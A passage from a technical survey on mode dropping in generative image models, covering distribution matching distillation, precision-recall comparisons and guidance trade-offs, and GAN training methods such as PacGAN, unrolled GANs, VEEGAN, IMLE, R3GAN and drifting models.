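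### Distillation into a few steps

One widely used way to distil a slow teacher into a fast student, distribution matching distillation (DMD), adds noise to the student's images and compares them with the teacher's distribution at the same noise level. *DistillAlign* (2026), a method for video, gives its objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\omega(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}_t\,\|\,\text{teacher}_t)\big],$$

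where $t$ is the noise level and $\omega(t)$ its weight. This is the reverse KL, with the teacher in place of the data. To lower it, training moves each student image in the direction in which the teacher's log density rises faster than the student's own.

*CoDMD* (2026) works out which mode is favoured by minimising the reverse KL when the teacher has several separate modes and the student can represent only one. If the student copies mode $j$ exactly, the reverse KL is $-\log\pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is that mode's weight in the teacher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reverse KL is 0.22 nats for the larger mode and 1.61 for the smaller, so copying the larger mode minimises it. If the copy is imperfect, the mismatch adds to the reverse KL. A student could therefore settle on the smaller mode if the mismatch there were more than 1.39 nats lower than for the larger mode.

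A student with enough capacity for both modes may still fail to recover one it has lost. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains that the reverse KL is evaluated only on the student's own samples, so nothing in the loss moves the student back toward a mode it no longer produces. In the example, covering both modes would lower the reverse KL from 0.22 nats to zero. But inside the larger mode, the student's and teacher's log densities already have the same slope, so the gradient is zero.

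This reasoning is exact only when the modes are separate. DMD also compares the distributions at high noise levels, where the modes overlap and the teacher's slope leans slightly towards the missing mode. How much this helps depends on the noise levels and weights used.

Distilled models often lack variety. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, found that Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo was only slightly more realistic than the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 but much less diverse. They attribute the loss of diversity to adversarial distillation, so this is not evidence about the reverse KL. The few-step models that Bartkowiak and colleagues tested also lacked variety, but their results do not isolate the effect of the divergence either.

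Several newer methods change the objective. *FVGen* (2025), which generates new views of a scene, uses a softened reverse KL meant to avoid mode collapse. *Universal Inverse Distillation for Matching Models with Real-Data Supervision* (2025) shows that one general scheme gives DMD when it uses a KL loss and SiD, a rival method, when it uses the ordinary denoising loss. The scheme also lets real data into the distillation without a discriminator. Real examples from a missing mode could in principle provide a training signal that the student's own samples lack.

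*SGMD* (2026) replaces the reverse KL with a Fisher divergence, and reports that this gives smoother corrections over a wider range in a test where the target is two Gaussians weighted 0.75 and 0.25. But the student in that test always consists of two equally weighted Gaussians, so it cannot drop a mode by giving it less weight. The Fisher divergence, averaged over the student's samples, may even be worse for coverage. If a student copies one of two well-separated modes exactly, the Fisher divergence is almost zero, whereas the reverse KL is about $-\log\pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the copied mode's weight in the target. Any advantage in coverage would have to come from the noisier levels or from easier training.

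### Precision and recall of well-known generators

In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected precision and recall for generators of ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels. Both measures use nearest-neighbour balls in a feature space and have the flaws described earlier. The generators include their own drifting models, which produce an image in one step.

| Generator | Type | Steps | Precision | Recall |
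|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 1 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 250 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Flow matching | 250 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting model, pixel B/16 | Drifting | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Drifting model, pixel L/16 | Drifting | 1 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Drifting model, latent B/2 | Drifting | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Drifting model, latent L/2 | Drifting | 1 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

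BigGAN-deep has the highest precision and by far the lowest recall, which fits a trade-off between the two. The rest of the table fits less well. DiT-XL/2 beats StyleGAN-XL on both measures, and SiT-XL/2 equals or beats DiT-XL/2 on both. For five of the eight models, another model does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. The exceptions are BigGAN-deep, SiT-XL/2 and the small latent drifting model.

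One pair of numbers per model cannot show what each model is capable of, because every generator has settings that move it along a curve between sample quality and coverage. With guidance, SiT-XL/2 has a recall of 0.59 and an FID of 2.06. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching*, measured the same network without guidance and got a recall of 0.67 and an FID of 11.17. Their sampler used fewer steps, so the comparison is not exact, but the change in recall is larger than the 0.03 gap between SiT-XL/2 and the best drifting models. Two models with identical curves would also appear to show a trade-off if their developers reported different points.

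Deng and colleagues measured their own models but copied the other values in the table from earlier papers. Recall depends on details such as the number of real images in the comparison, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Curves instead of points

A fairer way to compare models is to vary each model's settings and plot all the results. The best results form a *Pareto front*, the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

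Astolfi and colleagues drew such fronts for four versions of Stable Diffusion, using captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They varied the guidance weight and tried filtering, which makes several images for a prompt and keeps the ones that match it best. A higher guidance weight and filtering both raised realism and agreement with the prompt but reduced diversity. The largest gains in agreement came from raising the guidance weight from about 1 to 3. Above a weight of 7.5, realism stopped improving in most cases.

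They also found that no model was best at everything. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 were the most diverse, while the newer version XL followed prompts best. When they repeated the test with photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, the differences in quality between regions grew as the settings moved towards realism.

The precision-recall fronts depend on the feature space used to compute them. Version XL was far from the front with features from the FID network, which respond to fine texture. With features that reflect content more, it had the highest realism of all. Its images were smooth and lacked fine detail, which may have lowered its scores in the first comparison.

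Other curves also suggest that strong guidance reduces coverage. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that raising the guidance weight above 2 increased precision but worsened recall and FID. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) compared ordinary guidance, guidance at middle noise levels, and feedback guidance, which adjusts the strength during sampling. Ordinary guidance could hardly improve quality without a large loss of diversity, while feedback guidance reached a similar range of recall with clearly better precision.

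A better FID does not always mean a better precision-recall curve. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) tested several guidance methods on two ImageNet models. The methods differed clearly in plots of FID against how often a classifier recognised the images, but less clearly in plots of precision against recall. Some of the progress in guidance may therefore be in FID alone.

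Whether the trade-off between precision and recall shows up also depends on the reference images. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) compared images made at various guidance weights with images that the same model had made at a weight of 5. Precision and recall both peaked at 5 and fell on either side, so the trade-off did not appear. Lower weights gave more varied scenes, but that variety could not raise recall because the reference set lacked it.

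Peng and colleagues made the largest recent change in a curve. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict the direction from a noisy image towards a clean one. A noisy image could usually have come from many clean images, so the network learns the average direction. Peng and colleagues gave the network an extra random code, made eight predictions with different codes, and trained the network only on the prediction closest to the correct direction, so that different codes could lead to different images. Ten passes through the data, less than 3% of the original training compute, were enough to adapt SiT-XL/2.

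The quality measure is a combined Fréchet distance over six feature spaces, where lower is better. At a recall of about 67%, the distance was 19.22 for the original model, 14.94 for the adapted model, and 5.91 for the adapted model with autoguidance. Under guidance, the original model steadily lost recall, while the adapted one lost little or none and at some settings gained some. For a stronger model, RAEv2, the distance at 70% recall fell from 16.83 to 3.18. Continuing SiT-XL/2's ordinary training brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from extra training alone.

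Fréchet distance also rises when modes are missing, so the vertical axis of these curves does not measure quality alone. The adapted model offers better trade-offs between quality and coverage, but it does not eliminate the trade-off. When Peng and colleagues increased the influence of the random code, recall rose and precision fell.

A similar tradeoff occurs with text. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) found that changing the temperature of text diffusion models traded quality for diversity, and that a form of guidance that rewards diversity gave better combinations of the two.

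### Whether the exchange is unavoidable

A model that matched the data distribution exactly would have perfect precision and perfect recall, as the two narrow curves in the first example show. The trade-off between sharpness and coverage must therefore come from a limit on the model, from the objective, or from how people draw samples.

Some limits on the model do force this trade-off, such as the limited steepness discussed earlier, though a diffusion model can ease that one by taking many steps. Taking too few steps also produces bad samples. In a one-dimensional test by Peng and colleagues, ordinary flow matching put 4.09% of its samples where there were no data when it used 4 steps, 0.76% with 32, and 0.51% with 2,000. Most of the bad samples at 4 steps therefore came from the small number of steps and not from what the network had learned. Using guidance to remove them reduces coverage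 unnecessarily, because more steps would have removed most of them.

Sample quality can improve without reducing coverage, even with a fixed model and a fixed number of steps. Suppose a generator produces all ten modes of its data correctly, but a tenth of its samples are bad. A filter that rejected only the bad samples would raise precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged. Truncation and low temperature reduce coverage because they remove unusual good images along with bad ones. Autoguidance comes closer to such a filter because the gap between the strong and the weak model indicates error rather than rarity. Its success on damaged models shows that this indicator can be accurate when the two models share the same fault.

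The drifting models make an image in one step with recall similar to that of models that take 250 steps, though their precision is slightly lower. This result weakens an earlier argument, cited by Tran and colleagues, that a generator can hardly combine high quality, good coverage and fast sampling.

The strongest reason to expect some trade-off between quality and coverage to remain is that rare content has so few training examples. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a kind of image that makes up one in 100,000 has about 13 examples. A larger network cannot learn everything such images might contain from 13 photographs. Unless it can learn from similar content, it will copy the examples, produce poor variations on them or leave them out. For common content, examples are plentiful, and the gains of Peng and colleagues show that the point where higher quality starts to reduce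 coverage was not fixed.

Astolfi and colleagues left open whether the trade-offs they found are fundamental. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion have lost diversity at least partly because of developers' priorities. Developers have mostly tuned such models to please people who judge one image at a time, and these judgments don't reward a model for producing varied images.

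## Training methods designed to keep every mode

Most methods for preventing mode dropping change how GANs train. Each targets one cause: a discriminator that judges images one at a time, alternating updates to the generator and discriminator, latent vectors that never produce some of the data, or an objective that penalises missing modes too little. Flow-GAN and prescribed GANs also add objective terms that reward likelihood or a wider spread of samples.

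### Judging several images at once

If a generator keeps producing the same convincing image of the digit 1, a discriminator that scores one image at a time cannot detect the repetition, which is obvious when the images are viewed together.

Minibatch discrimination, which Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds a layer just before the discriminator's output layer. The new layer compares each image's features with those of the other images in the batch and sums the similarities. The output layer receives these sums along with the image's own features. Real and generated images go in separate batches, so near-copies from the generator produce much higher sums than real images do.

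*PacGAN* uses a simpler method called packing. The discriminator receives $m$ images, either all real or all generated, joined into one input, and outputs one probability for the whole set. For example, five greyscale digits become a single input with five channels. Only the discriminator's first layer grows, while the generator and the loss stay the same.

To see why this helps, suppose the data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Generator A spreads its samples evenly between 0.2 and 1. Generator B covers the whole range, but with density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. The total variation distance from the data is $0.2\times1 = 0.2$ for A and $0.5\times0.4 = 0.2$ for B, so a discriminator that measured this distance on single numbers would penalise them equally.

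Pairs of real numbers fill a unit square with density 1. Pairs from A fill only a square with area $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so A's distance is the area left empty, 0.36. Pairs from B have density $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on a quarter of the unit square, $0.6\times1.4 = 0.84$ on half of it, and $1.4^2 = 1.96$ on the remaining quarter. B's distance is the total shortfall below density 1, $0.25\times0.64 + 0.5\times0.16 = 0.24$. The gap between A's and B's distances widens with larger sets.

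| Numbers judged together | Distance for A | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A never produces a number below 0.2, so a set that contains one cannot have come from A, and larger real sets are more likely to contain one. For sets of $m$ numbers, A's distance from the real data is $1-0.8^m$, which *PacGAN* proves is the largest possible for any generator whose distance is 0.2 when $m=1$.

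However, packing doesn't favour coverage over realism. Total variation distance is symmetric, so a generator that covered all the data but placed 20% of its samples outside the data's range would also score 0.36 in pairs. The example also depends on the choice of distance. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN loss measures, A is already worse with single numbers, at 0.075 nats against 0.021 for B. In pairs the values are 0.145 and 0.041, so both roughly double and their ratio hardly changes. Packing may therefore help in practice mainly because real discriminators are imperfect and detect a lack of variety more easily in a set.

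The experiments are more convincing than the theory. On a grid of 25 small Gaussians, an ordinary GAN covered 17.3 modes on average. Packing two samples raised this to 23.8, and packing four raised it to 24.8. With four, the share of samples close to a mode fell slightly, from 94.8% to 93.6%. Varying the number of discriminator parameters about tenfold had little effect, so the extra parameters that packing adds to the first layer probably don't explain the gain.

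Minibatch discrimination was less reliable in the same tests. It covered 23.8 modes on the grid, but only 4.3 of the eight modes in a ring of Gaussians, where the ordinary GAN covered 6.3. Only 37% of its samples on the ring were close to a mode, compared with 98% for the ordinary GAN.

Packing also helped with celebrity photographs. *PacGAN* repeated Arora and Zhang's near-duplicate test with batches of 1,024 faces and four sizes of discriminator. Depending on the discriminator's size, 42% to 100% of batches from the ordinary GAN contained a duplicate, compared with 0% to 33% when two images were packed together. This is evidence of more variety, but it does not show whether the extra faces covered parts of the data that the ordinary GAN had missed.

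### Simulating the discriminator's next updates

In ordinary GAN training, each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, which encourages collapse. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed the generator's loss to take the discriminator's next updates into account. One training step works as follows:

1. Starting from the current discriminator, simulate $K$ updates to it while holding the generator fixed.
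2. Calculate the generator's loss with the resulting discriminator.
3. Update the generator, including in the gradient the effect that changing the generator would have had on the $K$ simulated updates.
4. Discard the simulated discriminator and give the real one an ordinary update.

Write $\theta_G$ for the generator's parameters, $\theta_D^K$ for those of the simulated discriminator, and $f$ for the GAN objective. The generator's gradient is

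$$\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}.$$

Training the discriminator $K$ times before each generator update would give only the first term. The second term describes how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. If the generator starts to concentrate on one kind of image, the simulated discriminator lowers its score for that kind, so the loss rises before the collapse happens.

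A game with two numbers shows the effect. The generator adjusts $a$ to lower the product $ab$, while the discriminator adjusts $b$ to raise it. The solution is $a=b=0$, but small alternating updates circle around it. If the generator's objective accounts for one discriminator step of size $\eta$, $b$ becomes $b+\eta a$ and the objective becomes $ab + \eta a^2$. The extra term pulls $a$ towards zero, so the updates spiral in towards the solution.

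Metz and colleagues found much the same with a ring of eight Gaussians. The ordinary GAN moved from one mode to the next and never covered more than one at a time, while a GAN with ten simulated steps soon spread over all eight. On CIFAR-10, they searched for the image from each generator that came closest to a real photograph. The mean squared error fell from 0.0231 with no simulated steps to 0.0181 with ten. Among four versions, with 0, 1, 5 and 10 steps, the ten-step version gave the best match for 61% of the photographs and the ordinary GAN for fewer than 1%. Images from all four versions looked equally good.

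Other results are less consistent. When Metz and colleagues trained small GANs on digits in random colours, one simulated step made the range of colours worse. For the smallest network, five steps improved the range but ten did not. *VEEGAN* later repeated the reconstruction test on CIFAR-10 with another network and found the opposite result: the unrolled GAN had a higher error (0.013) than the ordinary one (0.0084).

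The computation per training step grows in proportion to $K$, and *VEEGAN* reports that its unrolled GAN ran a few orders of magnitude slower than the other methods. Proportional growth over a handful of steps would cause a much smaller slowdown, so the implementation may have contributed.

### Tying hidden vectors to the real data

If a generator never produces a certain kind of image, the discriminator may have almost no slope in the direction of that kind, and the generator then gets no signal to start making it. *VEEGAN* adds a signal that does not pass through the discriminator. It trains a third network, the *reconstructor* $F$, to turn images back into hidden vectors. Training pursues two goals:

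- When $F$ receives real images, its outputs should follow the standard normal distribution from which hidden vectors come.
- When $F$ receives a generated image $G(z)$, it should return the original $z$. The penalty for missing this goal is the average of $\|z - F(G(z))\|^2$.

A generator that drops a mode can't meet both goals. Suppose the data have two equal modes and the hidden vector $z$ is a single number. If $F$ meets the first goal by mapping real images to a normal distribution, it might map one mode to negative numbers and the other to positive ones. If the generator makes only the first mode, $F$ then returns a negative number for every generated image. The squared error is at least $z^2$ for every positive $z$, so the penalty averages at least 0.5. The generator can lower it by using positive values of $z$ for the second mode. If $F$ instead learns to undo the collapsed generator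 perfectly, it has had no training on the missing mode, so its outputs for real images are unlikely to follow a normal distribution.

The rest of the objective uses a discriminator that scores an image and a hidden vector together. The discriminator estimates a form of the reverse KL, so the protection of coverage probably comes from the reconstruction penalty. A comparison with ALI, an earlier method with a similar discriminator but no such penalty, supports this. On a grid of 25 Gaussians, ALI captured 15.8 modes and VEEGAN captured 24.6. On Stacked MNIST, ALI captured 16 of the 1,000 digit combinations and VEEGAN captured 150. The two methods also train with different losses, which may explain part of the difference.

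*VEEGAN* proves that the generator matches the data if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the global minimum, but not that training will reach it. In a harder test, with ten Gaussians in 1,200 dimensions, VEEGAN found only 5.5 modes on average, though the other methods found three at most.

Despite VEEGAN's coverage, only 53% of its samples on the ring and 40% on the grid were close to a mode. On the ring, 99% of the ordinary GAN's samples were close to a mode, but always the same one. VEEGAN had no clear advantage on photographs. Its reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0068, compared with 0.0067 for ALI and 0.0084 ± 0.002 for an ordinary GAN.

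The reconstruction penalty in *VEEGAN* compares hidden vectors rather than images. When *VEEGAN* replaced it with a pixel-by-pixel comparison of real images and their reconstructions, the generator produced nothing recognisable at any setting tried.

### Mode counts on Stacked MNIST

Researchers compared these methods on Stacked MNIST for several years. The table gives the average number of combinations found, out of 1,000, in three set-ups. Within each column, the generators have the same design and the discriminators differ only as each method requires. *VEEGAN* introduced the first set-up. Metz and colleagues devised the other two, in which the discriminator is a quarter or half the size of the generator.

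| Training method | First set-up | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, original runs | 99 | 31 | 628 |
| Ordinary GAN, repeated by *PacGAN* | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| Unrolled GAN | 49 | 327 | 817 |
| VEEGAN | 150 | – | – |
| PacGAN, 2 images | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| PacGAN, 4 images | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

In the last two columns, the unrolled GAN used ten simulated steps, and *PacGAN* trained five times as long as Metz and colleagues did. Longer training alone does not seem to explain the higher counts, because in the repeated runs of the ordinary GAN one count rose and the other fell.

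Packing did best in the first two set-ups. In the first, its reverse KL divergence over the 1,000 combinations was about 0.06 nats, close to the 0.02 that a perfect generator would average, so it also produced them in nearly the right proportions. With the half-size discriminator, packing, minibatch discrimination and unrolling all did about equally well. In the first set-up, packing four images added about 14,000 parameters to the discriminator's 4.3 million, whereas minibatch discrimination increased the total to 48 million.

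The set-up affects these counts more than the method does, though. Minibatch discrimination found 25 of the 1,000 combinations in one column and 837 in another. Metz and colleagues chose small networks because ordinary GANs of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 without any special method. Baseline results differ between papers even on the simplest mixtures. An ordinary GAN found 3.3 of the grid's 25 modes in *VEEGAN*'s tests and 17.3 in *PacGAN*'s, and *VEEGAN* notes in a footnote that some settings recover all 25. These counts show that a special method can help a GAN that drops modes, but they are poor evidence that a well-tuned GAN needs one.

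### Matching every real example to a sample

Li and Malik argue for changing the objective itself. A generator that is free to drop modes can ignore part of its training data, which leaves too little to train a large network well. They therefore want training to follow maximum likelihood, even for generators with no computable density. Their method, implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), repeats these steps:

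1. Draw a large pool of samples from the generator, at least as many as there are real examples.
2. Pick a random batch of real examples and find the nearest sample in the pool for each one.
3. Keep these matches fixed, along with the hidden vectors behind them, and adjust the generator to bring each matched sample closer to its real example.
4. Draw a new pool and start again.

For real examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and samples $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_m$, training minimises the expected value of

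$$\sum_{i=1}^n \min_j \|\tilde x_j - x_i\|^2.$$

GAN training pushes each generated sample to resemble real data, which the generator can achieve while ignoring some of the data. Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation (IMLE) instead finds the generated sample nearest to each real example and moves it closer. If the generator misses a mode, every real example in that mode is far from its nearest sample and adds a large distance to the loss. The gradient on that sample grows with the distance, so it does not vanish when the generator is far from the data.

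The sum is connected to likelihood because a model with high density around a real example is likely to produce a sample near it. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* proves that a weighted version of the sum has the same minimum as maximum likelihood under several conditions. The model must have a smoothly varying density and a single best setting of its parameters. It must also be possible to shift the distribution anywhere without changing its shape, and to concentrate it more tightly around a point. The other three conditions are technical.

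The correct weight for each example depends on the density that the best model would give it, which nobody knows beforehand. Minimising the usual unweighted sum is equivalent to maximum likelihood only if the best model gives every training example the same density. Otherwise, according to the paper, it minimises an upper bound, which should be fairly tight because a capable model would not give some examples a much lower density than others. That is doubtful for photographs, whose log densities vary greatly with their content. The theorem also assumes that the model has a density, which the networks in the experiments, like GANs, do not have. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not show that it performs maximum likelihood on images.

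The objective also does little to correct the proportions of the modes. The distance to the nearest of $k$ samples shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of independent ways in which examples of a mode can vary. If $d$ is 50, generating a mode at a tenth of the correct rate increases the squared distances by only about 10%. The objective does not directly penalise bad samples either, since a sample that is not the nearest to any real example does not affect the sum.

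The main computational burden is the search for nearest samples. Comparing 50,000 real digits with 50,000 generated ones takes 2.5 billion distance calculations, so IMLE relies on fast search algorithms to scale up. Covering all the data also requires a larger network, and the one used for CIFAR-10 had more capacity than a typical GAN of the time. The choice of distance also matters. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* compared pixels. By that measure, a digit shifted sideways can be farther from the original than a different digit in the same place. The method also works with distances in a feature space, but it then misses any differences that the space does not capture.

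The original IMLE paper gives little evidence of coverage. IMLE's log-likelihood on MNIST, estimated by kernel density estimation, was 257 nats. This is higher than a GAN's score, but k-means centres score higher than IMLE, so the result does not show that all modes are present. Samples from the three image collections looked varied and not especially blurred, but the paper does not report mode counts or recall.

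### A paired loss with two penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, revisited GAN training with newer losses and network designs. Their model, R3GAN, uses a loss from 2018 that compares real and generated images in pairs. If $D$ gives higher scores to images that look real, the generator lowers the average of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{D(x) - D(G(z))}\big),$$

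where $x$ is a random real image. The discriminator tries to do the opposite. Under the ordinary loss, the generator only has to move its samples past a single boundary between real and generated images, and they can all cross it at the same place. Under the paired loss, each sample has to compete with real images from every mode.

The ordinary non-saturating loss and the paired loss weight the gradient on a generated image differently. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image a score of 3, real images from a mode the generator covers also score 3, and real images from a missing mode score 8. The non-saturating loss gives the gradient a weight of $1/(1+e^3) \approx 0.05$, so the generator hardly changes. The paired loss gives it a weight of 0.5 when the real image comes from the covered mode and 0.99 when it comes from the missing one. The generator therefore keeps changing as long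 as some real images score higher than the generated one, although the direction of the change still depends on the discriminator's slope at the generated image.

Huang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, while the paired loss has none that correspond to dropped modes. Gradient descent may still fail to reach a good minimum, and they prove that training with the paired loss alone does not always converge. They therefore add two penalties on the squared slope of the discriminator, one at real images ($R_1$) and one at generated images ($R_2$). These penalties flatten the discriminator so that it no longer pushes the generator away once the generator matches the data. Their proof of convergence applies only when training starts close to that solution.

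They tested the parts separately on Stacked MNIST with the same small network.

| Loss | Modes found | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |
| Paired, $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |
| Ordinary, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

This is a better test than most comparisons of mode counts, because only the loss changes. The second penalty made training stable, and pairing the images then recovered the missing combinations. StyleGAN uses a simplified form of minibatch discrimination for the same purpose. In an earlier test with a different network, that method raised the mode count only from 857 to 881.

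On photographs, R3GAN had better recall than several well-known GANs without losing quality. For faces at 256 × 256 pixels, it scored 0.49 on improved recall, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2, and had a better FID (2.75 against 3.78). On CIFAR-10, its recall was 0.57, compared with 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, although StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, its recall was 0.59, a little below that of many diffusion models, which is about 0.63.

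These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because R3GAN also uses a new network. In a series of shorter runs on faces, the new loss lowered FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and changes to the network then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues don't report recall for each step, so the network may account for much of the gain in coverage too. They had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

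### Attraction and repulsion

The drifting method of Deng and colleagues has no discriminator. Like IMLE, it moves samples towards real images, but it also pushes them away from one another. For a generated image $x$, the drift is

$$V(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[k(x,y)(y-x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[k(x,y)]} - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{model}}[k(x,y)(y-x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{model}}[k(x,y)]},$$

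with $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|/\tau}$. The first term points towards nearby real images and the second towards nearby generated ones, and the constant $\tau$ sets what counts as nearby. At each step, training calculates $x + V(x)$ for a batch of samples and adjusts the generator so that the same random inputs produce images closer to those targets. If the generator matches the data, the two terms cancel and the samples stop moving.

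The balance between attraction and repulsion is essential. In a short training run on ImageNet, the full method reached an FID of 8.46. Making the attraction 1.5 times as strong raised the FID to 41, and removing the repulsion raised it to 177.

If all the samples collapse onto one mode, attraction and repulsion within that mode largely cancel, but the real images in other modes still attract the samples. Deng and colleagues showed this on two-dimensional data with two modes, where training recovered both modes from a generator that had collapsed onto one. They did not repeat this test with images.

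The pull can be extremely weak when modes are far apart. Suppose half of the data sit at 0 and half at 1, and every generated sample sits at 0. The drift towards the missing mode is $e^{-1/\tau}/(1+e^{-1/\tau})$, which is 0.12 for $\tau=0.5$ but only 0.007 for $\tau=0.2$ and $2\times10^{-9}$ for $\tau=0.05$. On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues combined $\tau$ values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2, measured relative to the average distance between images. They also rescaled the drift to a fixed average size, which amplifies a weak pull if the other drifts in the batch are weak too.

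The method may also have trouble matching the proportions of the modes. With a Gaussian $k$, which performed slightly worse on ImageNet, the drift points in the direction where the smoothed log density of the data rises faster than that of the samples. Distribution matching distillation compares slopes in a similar way, and such slopes depend little on the weights of well-separated modes.

Distances therefore have to be meaningful, and the method did not work on ImageNet without a pretrained network to supply features. A better feature network lowered FID from 8.46 to 3.36 with the same generator. The best feature network and the best generator each took 1,280 passes through the data to train. Sampling takes little compute by comparison, because the generator makes an image in one step.

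Drifting models have similar recall to diffusion models on ImageNet, which is encouraging. But recall is a poor measure of how well a model covers rare or underweighted modes, and drifting models may be weak there. The short runs compared each batch of samples with at most 64 real images of the same class, and a kind of image that makes up 1% of its class would be absent from 53% of sets of 64. Deng and colleagues prove that zero drift guarantees matching distributions in some special cases, but this remains unproven in general.
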